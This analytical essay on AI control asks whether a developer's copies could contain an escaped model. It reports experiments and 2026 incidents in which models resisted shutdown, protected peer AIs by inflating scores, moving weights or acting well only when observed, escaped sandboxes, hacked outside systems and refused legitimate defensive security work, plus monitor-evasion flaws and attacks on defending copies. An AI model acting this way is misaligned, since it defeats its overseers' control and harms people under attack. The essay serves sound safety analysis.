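Potter and colleagues studied this choice in 2026, and *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* repeated their main experiments on five models: GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. In one scenario, the model marks 20 of another AI's answers, knowing that a low score will lead to that AI's retirement. In another, it has to delete files, including the other AI's weights, from a server that is about to close. The researchers recorded whether the model inflated the marks, disabled the shutdown setting, behaved well only when observed, or moved the weights to another server, which would be an escape with help from a copy on the inside.

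The tested model also saw a record of its past work with the other AI, with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Across 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and score, the models tended to favour the other AI even when the record was poor, and more so when it was good. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original results, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. The direction of the effect therefore seems fairly reliable, but not its size.

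Yang notes in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* that models often protect each other without any explicit incentive. If this also holds when a model escapes, that model might not need to recruit the models defending against it.

One result is more encouraging for the developer. The replication replaced the AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, and the four models tested were about as protective of the human. Their behaviour therefore looks more like reluctance to get a colleague sacked than special loyalty to other AIs, and defenders with that reluctance might be just as protective of the people an escaped model was attacking. Models protected the other AI least when it was described as an untrustworthy colleague, which is presumably how a developer would describe the escaped model.

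The models were not simply confused about their instructions. In 99% of the transcripts in which Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its reasoning acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and gave a justification, according to another model that classified them. Some models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, sometimes refused the work outright on the grounds that the shutdown was unethical. Refusal is better for the developer than sabotage, because the developer can see it and reassign the work, but it still leaves the developer with one fewer defender.

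The scenarios are artificial, and none involves an AI that has escaped and is harming people. They give some reason to doubt that *f* would be 1 in a real defence, but we can't estimate its true value from them.

### Faults that depend on the situation

The best reply for the developer is that one unusual situation may have caused the escape, and that the developer's other copies are fine. Experiments on shutdown give this some support. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, 2026) reports that models differed substantially in how readily they interfered with a shutdown mechanism, and that their behaviour depended on how strong and clear the instruction to allow shutdown was and where it appeared in the prompt. However, some models still interfered in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to.

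The same weights can therefore be obedient under one set of instructions and much less obedient under another. This makes a context-specific failure quite plausible, and it means a developer can't infer much about its defenders from the same model's good record with customers. Oddly, the models were less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's messages), which is where a developer would naturally put a defender's orders.

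Hunting an escaped model is also an unusual situation. The stakes are high, finding every copy may be impossible, and success means that another model gets shut down. The defenders may also find messages from the escaped model asking for help. This combines the impossible tasks and shared messages of the Hugging Face attack with the choice in the peer-protection experiments. To learn its value of *f*, a developer would have to test its copies under those conditions before an escape.

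Even small changes to how the copies run could change *f*. In the replication, longer reasoning before acting made Gemini 3 Flash more protective of other AIs but Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 less protective. A developer that cut reasoning time to run more defenders on the same chips could therefore raise or lower *f* without knowing which.

### Substitute defenders

A developer that distrusts its copies could instead use an older model, another developer's model, or a retrained version of its own.

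Older models are less capable defenders. If it takes ten older copies to do the work of one current copy, 100 older defenders for each escaped copy are equivalent to only ten current copies, and the two sides are evenly matched when *k* is 10. If the escaped model uses methods that the older model can't understand, no number of older copies will be enough.

Small models would be cheap to run in large numbers, but they may also be more likely to protect another AI. The replication tested five sizes of the Qwen3.5 model, with between 2 billion and 397 billion weights, and the smaller ones were generally more likely to do this, though the trend wasn't steady.

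An older model from the same developer is also a close relative of the escaped one. Wijk and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how differently related models behave, because two OpenAI models took part in the attack. Sol accounted for 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in their main dataset and about 5% of the roughly 700 attackers, or about 35 agents. An unreleased research model accounted for almost all the rest. These figures suggest that roughly 30% of the Sol agents on the board joined the attack, compared with about 60% of the research model's. The investigators don't make this comparison, the percentages are rounded, and the two models' agents may have been on the board at different times. If the difference is real, a related model would be a better defender than an identical copy, but still unreliable.

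A developer can use another developer's model against an escaped one and still have far more copies. Anthropic's hardware at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 6,600 GB200 racks, so a model running on 1% of it would outnumber an escaped model running on one rack by 66 to 1, if the two models need similar hardware. Getting permission is harder, because the rival would have to agree and the developer would have to let a competitor's model read its security logs. An open-weight model avoids both problems, since the developer can run it on its own chips, as Hugging Face did, but it will usually be less capable than the escaped model.

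Another participant in the discussion of Barak's essay expected AIs from the same company to have similar values, and AIs from different companies to have quite different ones. That would make a rival's model a good choice. The counter-argument is that companies train their models in broadly similar ways, which may produce similar faults. If developers reward models for passing tests, any of them may learn to cheat on the tests it can't pass. METR's collection of incidents covers all the major AI companies, and Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder. The five models in the peer-protection replication also each came from a different developer.

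Different models can have similar faults without having identical ones, though, and Schlatter's results suggest that the differences can be large. Suppose the developer divides the work between its own copies and a rival's model, and either half would be enough by itself. On the illustrative figures above, the developer's copies have a 69% chance of being unfaithful after an escape. If the rival's model has an unrelated 10% chance, both halves fail only 7% of the time. If the rival's model is instead 40% likely to be unfaithful when the developer's copies are, both fail 28% of the time, which is still much better than 69%. Both results assume that an unfaithful half doesn't sabotage the other.

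By retraining its copies, the developer would keep most of its advantage in numbers and perhaps most of the model's ability, but retraining takes time. If the escaped model doubles its copies every week, a developer that starts with 100 copies for each escaped one will have only 25 for each after two weeks of retraining. The developer also has to know what to correct, and soon after an escape it may not.

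The replication gives a reason to doubt that ordinary retraining would work. It tested OLMo-3-7B, a small model with published versions from several stages of training. The rates of the four kinds of misbehaviour added up to 16.3% after the first stage tested, 17.5% after the second and 15.1% in the final model. The total barely changed, but moving another AI's weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while behaving well only when observed rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. A developer that tested only for moving weights would have thought that training had largely fixed the problem. Going back to an earlier version wouldn't have helped either, because the earliest one tested misbehaved about as much as the last.

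This evidence comes from one small model, and a developer that retrained to remove a known fault might do better. It would still have to judge whether the improvement was real while the escaped model was at large. If it couldn't tell, it might leave all its copies idle, and *a* would then be zero even if the copies would have been faithful.

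## Why defenders may hold back

Even if all of a developer's copies are loyal, the developer may decide not to use them for defence. It may be unable to tell that they are loyal, and the most effective defences may be illegal, expensive or dangerous. Each copy it keeps off defensive work lowers the assigned share, *a*.

### Byrnes's argument

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. In his 2022 essay *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that in many scenarios even powerful good AGIs would fail to stop bad ones. An AI-generated abstract of the essay gives four reasons: attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the good AGIs, the good AGIs may lack resources, and some bad AGIs may be impossible to stop once they exist. The developer's advantage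 in copies addresses only the lack of resources.

According to the abstract, Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. He considers three extreme measures that might:

- Somebody could forcibly prevent anyone from building an AGI.
- People could rely on friendly AGIs that are not *corrigible*, meaning that they don't let people correct them or switch them off.
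- After an AGI had caused a catastrophe, people could build an enormous system of defence against all AGIs.

He thinks people are unlikely to take any of these measures because safe and powerful AGIs are hard to build, responsible people are reluctant to use them aggressively, and a small mistake could be disastrous.

The proposal for friendly AGIs that nobody can switch off is a direct response to hesitant defenders. Such an AGI could keep fighting when a nervous owner would have stopped a corrigible one, but nobody could stop it if it was wrong about who the enemy was.

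A participant in the 2024 exchange about autonomous replication similarly worried that full defence might require "really crazy things that organizations are unwilling to do". For example, a company might have to release a huge number of controlled AI agents, which might commit crimes, to take the easy money and unguarded resources before escaped models could. The participant noted that AI companies would have vast amounts of skilled AI labour, as escaped models would, but did not know which side would have the advantage.

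Both arguments are about nearly complete protection, and Byrnes's is about AIs more capable than those of 2026. Less drastic measures would probably be enough for a developer that only wants to keep an escaped model poor and busy hiding.

### What the law allows

If an escaped model could take over 1,000 badly secured machines, the developer's copies could break into all of them first, repair the flaws and leave. This might work very well, but it would involve 1,000 unauthorised break-ins. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and it has no general exception for victims who hack back. The developer's staff would therefore risk punishment that a court couldn't impose on the escaped model.

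The developer could ask each owner for permission, or go to the police, as Hugging Face did after the July attack. Governments can do more than companies. In 2021 a US court let the FBI delete attackers' software from hundreds of hacked email servers. But a court order takes time to get, and an American one doesn't cover a machine in another country.

Boaz Barak would not want the developer's copies to decide for themselves that a model's escape justified breaking the law. In an exchange with readers, he said that people sometimes break the law for moral reasons and that he did not want AI to have the same privilege. He suggested that certain jobs might need humans in charge for this reason. A model trained to behave this way would be safer to use, but it would not act against an escaped model on someone else's server until a person with the authority to act told it to.

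Embarrassment may make companies even more cautious. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A company in that position would probably hesitate to send its agents into other people's computers deliberately, even for a good cause.

Governments can also restrict the models. In June 2026, after reports that users could bypass the hacking safeguards in Anthropic's Fable 5, the Trump administration invoked export controls to stop the company from distributing that model or Mythos 5. It also initially asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 Sol (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed a law that would let regulators block the internal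 use of a model if its risks were unacceptable. This is reasonable in ordinary times, but after an escape it might prevent a developer from running the copies it needed for defence, unless the law had an exception for emergencies.

For now, the law mostly limits what the copies may do. They can still repair the developer's own systems, read its logs and warn likely victims. The law may therefore reduce each defender's effectiveness more than the number of defenders, which raises the exchange ratio, *k*.

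### Distrust and the pauses of 2026

After an escape, a developer would have reason to distrust its remaining copies, because they share the escaped model's weights. In 2026, companies that found their models misbehaving often switched some of them off.

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters if they could run code or use tools with access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company fairly quickly restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then decided case by case which other work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards models for doing well on tasks. This pause lasted two weeks and applied to its latest models intended for release.

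Anthropic then halted some of its reinforcement learning after its agents took unauthorised action on the internet, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). It also suspended certain tests of hacking ability. In one of the incidents behind these decisions, an early version of a model kept working on an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to an outsider's system, according to the company's filing for its stock market debut, described in NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

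OpenAI's September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days and covered reinforcement learning and the internal use of frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

| Period | Company | What it held back | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
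| July and August | OpenAI | Tool use by frontier models in research clusters; some reinforcement learning | Smaller training runs; customer products |
| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning; some hacking tests | Other training |
| September, until 1 October | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Tests of its defences by AI agents |
| November until at least January | Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model | Security, alignment and safety work |

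A pause may be prudent and still reduce the assigned share. A model that can't run code or use tools is not much use for security work. If an escaped model doubled its copies every week, it would have three times as many after an 11-day pause. A developer that began with 100 defenders for each escaped copy would restart with about 34. (A long pause in training would also weaken the race version of the argument, in which the developer keeps improving its models.)

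The research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack is a more extreme case. OpenAI understandably deactivated it and encrypted its weights. But if a copy had escaped, OpenAI would by its own choice have had no copies of that model running, and the developer's 10,000 to 1 lead would have been 0 to 1. OpenAI could still have used GPT-5.6 Sol, which it describes as the less capable of the two.

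A developer could instead run the copies and watch them closely. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring needs about 20% as much compute as the models it monitors. Hardware that could run 1,200 unmonitored defenders could therefore run about 1,000 monitored ones, a loss of one-sixth, which is small compared with leaving them all idle.

Monitoring the defenders only works if they can't evade it. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the two organizations that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

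OpenAI seems to regard its distrust as temporary. In the August post that described the pauses, it also predicted that models would soon do most security work, "including defending against other models". In September, however, OpenAI repeated that it would slow or stop the development or use of any system it could not sufficiently safeguard. After an escape, that commitment could conflict with relying on models for defense.

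### Pauses that leave defence running

The later pauses did more to protect security work. Before OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. OpenAI therefore still had some AI agents working on defence during its broadest pause, and the repairs to Brotli will help other companies too.

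Anthropic went further when it delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number doesn't show how serious the issues were, but this kind of early hardening helps before anyone knows about an escape. The pause probably increased the share of Anthropic's effort that went into defence.

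Anthropic will also try out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later models. The wait doesn't apply to security, alignment and safety work, so a developer following this rule could still use its best model against an escaped one.

But the exemption begins only once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic has already pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. A model could easily escape before it is cleared, because developers have to run a new model to find out whether it is safe. The developer might then have to break its own rule or rely on older models.

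### The cost of taking copies off other work

A small defence would be affordable. At the prices worked out earlier, 1% of the hardware OpenAI had at the end of 2025 costs about $760,000 a day. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on compute to investigate the Hugging Face attack, which would pay for that hardware for about 5 to 20 days. If OpenAI would spend that much on an investigation, it would probably spend as much to find an escaped model.

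Half of the same hardware would cost about $38 million a day, and the developer would also lose revenue from any customers it stopped serving. During the August pause, OpenAI held back research but continued work on customer products. It would presumably have the same priorities after an escape, at least until the danger was obvious.

False alarms add to the cost. Suppose only one suspected escape in 20 is real, and the developer responds to each for a day before finding out whether it is real. The developer would spend about $15 million per real escape if it used 1% of its hardware each time, and about $760 million if it used half. A developer can therefore afford to respond early on a small scale, but it will want much better evidence before it takes half its copies off other work.

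Lost time may worry companies more than the price of compute. Anthropic warned investors in its filing that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Amodei called even a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic has had public shareholders since November, and they may be less patient than its founders.

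The developer also supplies all the resources for its defence, while much of the benefit goes to other people. If 1,000 copies spend a month protecting hospitals from an escaped model, the hospitals gain and the developer's rivals get a month's advantage. The developer still has a strong reason to help, because it is responsible for the escape. Its rivals have much less reason to contribute, which matters if the developer can trust only their models.

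### Models that refuse to help defenders

A developer can turn off the filters on its own copies, as OpenAI did for the tests that led to the July attack. The hospitals, companies and government agencies that an escaped model attacks have to use models as the developer sells them, with the filters on, and those models may refuse to help.

Hugging Face's account describes how this happened. Its security team needed a model to read thousands of real attack commands and samples of malicious code to find out what the attackers had done. A filter for dangerous material will find plenty in such a request, and the material is the same whether the sender wants to attack somebody or understand an attack. Hugging Face says only that it first tried frontier models through commercial services, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

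The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on its own hardware. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs within Hugging Face's systems.

The refusals set off a policy debate almost immediately. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, claimed that the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security" and that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones would do. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, found it infuriating that Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's models to defend against an attack by them. SANS, which trains security professionals, thought that the refusals, more than the break-in, were what companies' security chiefs would recognise first.

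Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. The refusals seem to have done little damage because the company already had the staff and hardware to run a large model itself. A hospital with no AI specialists would have had a much harder time. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised open models for letting defenders work "without asking anyone's permission", though his business depends on such models.

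In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that blocking these abilities will cause problems in the longer term because it also holds back security research. He expects new models to attack software written by older ones, so defenders will need the most capable models available. He concludes that attempts at control, including pauses, are futile because other developers are at most a few months behind. That goes too far, because a few months are valuable to defenders who use them to repair their systems, and a pause can still make it less likely that a developer's own model escapes.

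Refusals also make less sense after an escape. The escaped model runs from its own weights, without the developer's filters, so refusing to help a hospital defend itself does nothing to limit that model. The filters still stop human criminals from using the developer's copies, which is a good reason to keep them for the general public but a poor one to keep them for the people under attack.

### Vetted defenders

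One solution is to check the person instead of the request. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives approved security teams more use of its models' hacking abilities. OpenAI had added Hugging Face by 21 July, within days of the attack's disclosure, and encouraged other defenders to apply. Hugging Face's French origins therefore can't have been much of an obstacle to joining this programme, although Schneier had guessed that they probably kept it out of such arrangements.

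These programmes could greatly strengthen the outnumbered-rogue argument. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving customers, and a vetted customer could use some of it for defence without OpenAI having to reassign any compute. The copies defending an organisation would already be working for it and have access to its systems.

The main weakness is timing, as Hugging Face got its access after it had stopped the attack. An organisation that has never applied will have to fill in forms while an intruder is in its network, and those with the weakest security are probably the least likely to have applied. Developers could partly solve this by approving hospitals, utilities and other likely targets in advance. They could also set up an emergency procedure that gives victims temporary access within minutes, though criminals would certainly try to abuse it.

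### The case for restraint

Defenders sometimes have good reason to hold back, because an aggressive defence could release a second uncontrolled system. In OpenAI's September tests, agents told to look for ways out escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate when they were supposed to be isolated. Reassuringly, OpenAI found no easy route to the internet that would also have hidden the agents from its monitors. But a developer that sent thousands of such agents, with their filters off, after an escaped model would give them everything the July attackers had, as well as permission to break into machines.

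Suppose an escaped model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody pursues it, and a 1% chance if the developer releases unrestricted defenders. Releasing the defenders is worthwhile only if they have less than a 4% chance of causing a comparable catastrophe. A developer that had just lost control of the same model could hardly be confident that the risk was that low. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developer is willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong.

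The calculation is much more favourable for less dangerous jobs. A copy that reads logs on a machine with no internet connection can miss things or lie about them, but it can't attack anybody. A developer could put thousands of copies on such work and keep a few closely watched ones for anything involving other people's systems. This would avoid most of the danger of a second escape. But Byrnes doubts that ordinary security work is enough, and whether he is right depends on how strong an advantage attackers have.

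Governments might also become bolder in an emergency. Barak points to the pandemic, when they accepted measures that would have seemed unthinkable a few months earlier. They closed schools, businesses and borders within weeks. If an escaped model were visibly killing people, legal and commercial objections to a strong defence would probably disappear just as quickly.

An escaped model that was hiding would not provide such clear evidence, so governments might act too late. The measures they took in the pandemic also mostly worked by stopping activity. The closest equivalent for AI is an order to switch the models off, like the one governments gave in the Washington war game, and that would shut down the defenders too.

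## Offence, defence and hiding

A developer that has noticed the escape, trusts its copies and is willing to use them can still lose if the exchange ratio, *k*, is high, meaning that it takes many defending copies to offset one attacking copy.

Two copies with the same weights are equally capable, but one may have a much harder job. A copy attacking a hospital's network has to find only one way in, while a copy defending it has to close them all. The advantage switches if the attacker wants to alter patients' records for a year without anyone noticing, because the defender then has to catch it only once. So *k* depends on the kind of contest and on what the attacker wants, and it can also change as the two sides put more resources into it.

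### How scale changes the balance

Scholars of war use similar ratios. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, divide the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the defender's deployed forces. An old rule of thumb says attackers need three times as many soldiers as defenders where they try to break through. *k* is the inverse of this ratio, so it would be about a third for a ground attack.

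That rule implies that the same ratio holds for armies of any size. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that it often doesn't. In their example, a defender who can afford to wall off only half a border can't stop an attacker from going round the wall, but with twice the money the defender could close the gap. Before the Second World War, France fortified part of its eastern border but left the Belgian border open, partly because of the cost, and Germany attacked through the gap. If both sides had spent twice as much, the defence might have done better.

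Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore let the balance vary with the defender's investment, *D*. One of their two measures is:

ratio-for-success = D ÷ (the smallest attacking investment that achieves a chosen level of success)

If both investments are numbers of copies, this is *k*. A higher value means an easier attack.

Their invasion model shows how the balance can change. Suppose the attacker could strike at any of ten points, and each side can fit at most one unit of force at each point. The attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its force evenly, while the attacker concentrates its force.

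| Total force on each side | Defending force at each point | Attacking force that breaks through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The two sides are equal in every row, yet the attacker does well in the first three and fails completely in the last. At first, extra force helps the attacker exploit thinly held points, but eventually the defender holds every point well enough to leave no gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they expect it wherever a defender can cover every route of attack and fully covering a route blocks attacks along it.

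They doubt that missile defence works this way, because interceptors miss and a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of them. If each interceptor has a 50% chance of stopping its missile and the ship fires three at each, one missile in eight gets through. Eight missiles then produce one hit on average, and 80 missiles produce ten, even though the ship still fires three interceptors at each missile. Fraud by an escaped model might follow this pattern. If a fixed share of false invoices gets past the checks, ten times as many invoices lead to ten times the losses, even if the developer provides ten times as many checkers.

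A developer's lead of 10,000 to 1 can therefore give very different amounts of protection, depending on how much of the ground the defenders have covered.

### Lanchester's laws

The calculation that most favours the developer treats each copy of a model as a soldier. During the First World War, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published two laws describing how opposing forces reduce each other's numbers.

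His *linear law* applies when fighters meet one at a time, or when they fire into an area without aiming. A side's strength is then:

quality × number

Quality means how quickly one fighter can put enemies out of action. A side with 10,000 times fewer fighters needs 10,000 times the quality to be evenly matched.

The *square law* applies when every fighter can see and aim at every enemy. A larger force gains twice over, because it fires more shots and the enemy has to divide its own shots among more targets. Its strength is:

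quality × number²

The smaller side now needs 10,000², or 100 million, times the quality. If 100,000 copies fought 10 copies of equal quality, the larger side would lose 10 copies under the linear law. Under the square law its expected losses would be:

100,000 − √(100,000² − 10²) ≈ 0.0005

These figures assume that all 100,000 copies join the fight. If the developer assigns only 1,000, the escaped copies need 100 times the defenders' quality under the linear law and 10,000 times under the square law. An attacker with 100 times the defenders' quality has a *k* of 100 under the linear law and 10 under the square law.

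Both laws, under which ten escaped copies look hopeless, describe two forces that destroy each other. A developer and an escaped model would rarely do that. Somebody has to find the machine an escaped copy runs on and switch it off, because the developer's copies can't destroy it by outthinking it. The escaped model would gain little by destroying defending copies, because the developer could restart them from the same weights within minutes.

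The laws describe sabotage especially badly because the victims are usually hospitals, banks or power companies, which don't appear in the equations. An attacker that wipes a hospital's records has succeeded even if it loses every copy an hour later. The laws describe hiding no better, because a copy that nobody can find takes no losses and survives however many enemies it has.

The laws might work as a rough guide when both sides are trying to lock each other out of the same computers. Even then, one stolen administrator password could matter more than a thousand extra copies.

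### Finding flaws before the attacker does

Much hacking depends on flaws that the makers of a program don't know about, which security specialists call *zero days*. Garfinkel and Dafoe have a model for this too. A program contains *N* flaws, and each side finds flaws at random. One unit of effort finds one flaw on average until there are none left. With attacking effort *A* and defending effort *D*, neither greater than *N*, the number of flaws that the attacker finds and the defender has missed is, on average:

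A × (N − D) ÷ N

If a program has 1,000 flaws, the attacker's effort and the value of *k* change as follows:

| Flaws the defenders have found | Effort the attacker needs to expect one zero day | *k* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 90 |
| 500 | 2 | 250 |
| 900 | 10 | 90 |
| 990 | 100 | 10 |
| 999 | 1,000 | 1 |

After defenders have used 500 units of effort to fix half the flaws, an attacker can still expect to find a zero day with only two. A developer with 100 defenders for each attacker could fix well over half the flaws and still leave enough for an attacker to find one easily. Its position improves greatly as it fixes the last few per cent.

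The table overstates the danger in one way, since a single flaw rarely gets an attacker through several layers of defence. It is also calculated as if the two sides found flaws independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that the defender does better when both sides tend to find the same flaws. An escaped model and the developer's copies have the same weights, so they would probably look in many of the same places. In the extreme case where both search in the same order, a defender that stays one flaw ahead leaves the attacker nothing to exploit.

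Shared blind spots make copies poor reviewers of each other's work, but they help the developer here because the escaped model tends to miss the same flaws as the developer's copies. The escaped model could reduce that advantage by using a different model, such as an open-weight one, to search for flaws that it and its copies overlook.

The model leaves out the new flaws that programmers add when they change a program. It also counts a flaw as fixed once the defender finds it, but repairs can take years. Barak's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* gives the example of MD5, a method for checking that data is genuine. Researchers knew of weaknesses in it in 1996, and practical attacks appeared in 2004, yet many systems were still using it as late as 2020. Even if a million copies of an AI could find flaws in an afternoon, a hospital that installs updates once a year would remain vulnerable until its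 next update.

The flaws that OpenAI's agents found in 2026 and the more than 18,000 security issues that Anthropic fixed show that defenders can make many repairs. But we can't calculate *k* from them, because nobody knows how many flaws remain. A defender that fixed 18,000 flaws would be near the bottom of the table if there were 19,000 in total, and near the top if there were a million.

A developer could estimate how many flaws there are by having two teams search separately. If each team finds 100 flaws and 50 of them are the same, the first team has found half of the second team's flaws. It has probably found about half of all the flaws, so the total is around 200. But two teams of identical copies would overlap more than independent teams, which would make the estimate too low. The developer would get a better estimate by using a different model for each team.

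### Who has compute where it counts

No single value of *k* covers all hacking. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do, and concludes that the field is too varied for one answer about which side AI will help. Even estimates of what an offensive operation costs differ by a factor of a million.

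It can be true both that attackers need only one success and that they must get through all the defences, because each target has several layers of defence but an attacker can try many targets. Suppose a hospital has three layers and an attacker has a 10% chance of beating each. The attacker's chance of getting through all three is 0.1%. If it tries 1,000 such hospitals, it has a 63% chance of getting into at least one. Defence is therefore much easier when the escaped model needs a particular hospital than when any hospital will do.

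Lohn also lists the ability to provide local resources among defenders' advantages. This matters a great deal for the outnumbered-rogue argument, which depends on compute. A defender can put powerful hardware next to its own logs and have copies of its model read everything. An intruder must use the machines it has captured or send data back to its own hardware, and the traffic may reveal it.

However, a defender has this advantage only on systems it controls. On its own network, OpenAI would have far more compute than an escaped model with one GB200 rack. A hospital with a single eight-chip H100 machine would be outnumbered on its own network, with about one twenty-second of the escaped model's compute.

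The hospital is better off if the escaped model is also attacking other targets. If the model divides its rack equally among 100 hospitals, each hospital has more than four times as much compute as the model is using against it. But the model can choose when to concentrate on one hospital, and the hospital can't know when that will happen.

The developer could lend the hospital some of its copies. Organisations already buy protection from outside, and Lohn gives the example of one that gets antivirus software from one company and protection against floods of traffic from another. The escaped model would lose its lead inside the hospital if the developer's copies were already connected and had permission to act.

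### Attacks on the defending copies

An escaped model might be able to fool the copies that guard a network instead of having to get past them. Those copies have to read emails, files and log entries, and any of these could contain text designed to make a model give the wrong answer.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured how much compute it takes to create text that causes a model to make mistakes, and to train a model to resist such text. Most of their tests used models that sort text, for example by deciding whether an email is spam. The main attack adds ten tokens to the end of the text and keeps changing them until the model makes a mistake. The added tokens usually look like nonsense to a person.

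To defend a model, Howe and colleagues attacked it with altered texts, added those texts to its training data, retrained it and repeated the process. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%. The defence could take far less compute than the original training. In one test on spam, an attack using a millionth of the original training compute succeeded half the time. After defensive training that used a hundred-thousandth of that compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

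For each size of model, they then plotted the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the compute used for defensive training. Both axes were logarithmic, so a slope of 1 would mean that doubling the defender's compute forces the attacker to double its own. Every slope was below 1, so the attacker gained when both sides doubled their compute.

A slope below 1 makes a large lead in compute less valuable. If the slope were 0.5, a developer that used 10,000 times as much compute on defensive training would increase the compute needed for an attack only 100-fold. That could still be more compute than an escaped model with one rack has. The developer needs to train only once to protect every copy, while the attacker in these tests uses compute on each text it alters. Larger models also did better, and Howe and colleagues think that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough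 model could eventually take more compute than defending it.

An escaped model would have two advantages over an ordinary attacker. The main attack in these tests uses the target's weights to work out which tokens to change. Developers keep those weights secret, but an escaped model has a copy, so it could refine an attack in private before using it on the defenders. It could also choose a kind of attack the developer hadn't prepared for. Larger models trained to resist attack text at the end of a prompt also resisted it fairly well when it was inserted slightly earlier, but no model reliably resisted it at the beginning.

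The developer could retrain its defenders so that their weights no longer match the escaped model's, and put separate filters in front of them. Howe and colleagues didn't test combinations of defences. Their models had at most 14 billion weights, and sorting emails is much simpler than defending a network, so we can't use their slopes to set a value of *k* for a frontier model. But the slopes are a reason to doubt that *k* stays constant as both sides spend more.

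### The dispute over biology

Biological attack is the most serious challenge to the developer's lead. In the discussion of Barak's essay, one reader guessed that 50 experts, with plenty of money and perhaps ten years, could in principle create a weapon that would kill most people if nobody stopped them directly. Barak replied, "I think we have a good shot" with the intelligence of 5,000 experts, 100 times as many, trying to foresee and prepare for such attacks.

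The reader thought that even preventing the deaths of more than 30% of people might take over 5,000 experts, which would put *k* well above 100. Another participant doubted the proposed weapon was feasible and expected people to find a way to counter it.

These numbers are guesses. Barak said that he was no expert in biology and found it hard to argue about such scenarios. But the disagreement matters for the argument because a developer with 10,000 copies for each escaped one, and 1% of them assigned to defence, has a 100 to 1 lead, which Barak thought would probably be enough and the reader thought might not be.

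They also disagreed about how much harder an attack gets as it gets larger. Barak guessed that killing 99% of people would take ten times as much effort as killing 90%, or perhaps more. The reader guessed about twice as much. If *k* is 100 for the smaller attack, it is 10 for the larger one on Barak's guess and 50 on the reader's. A developer with 20 useful defenders for each attacker would then be safe from the larger attack if Barak is right but not if the reader is, and unsafe from the smaller attack either way.

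The reader added that an AI trying to take over might not need to kill nearly everyone. If it controlled 0.1% of the world's resources and destroyed 99.95% of everyone else's, the others would be left with about 0.05% of the original total, half as much as the AI. Barak agreed that surviving an attack that killed 90% of people would be little comfort.

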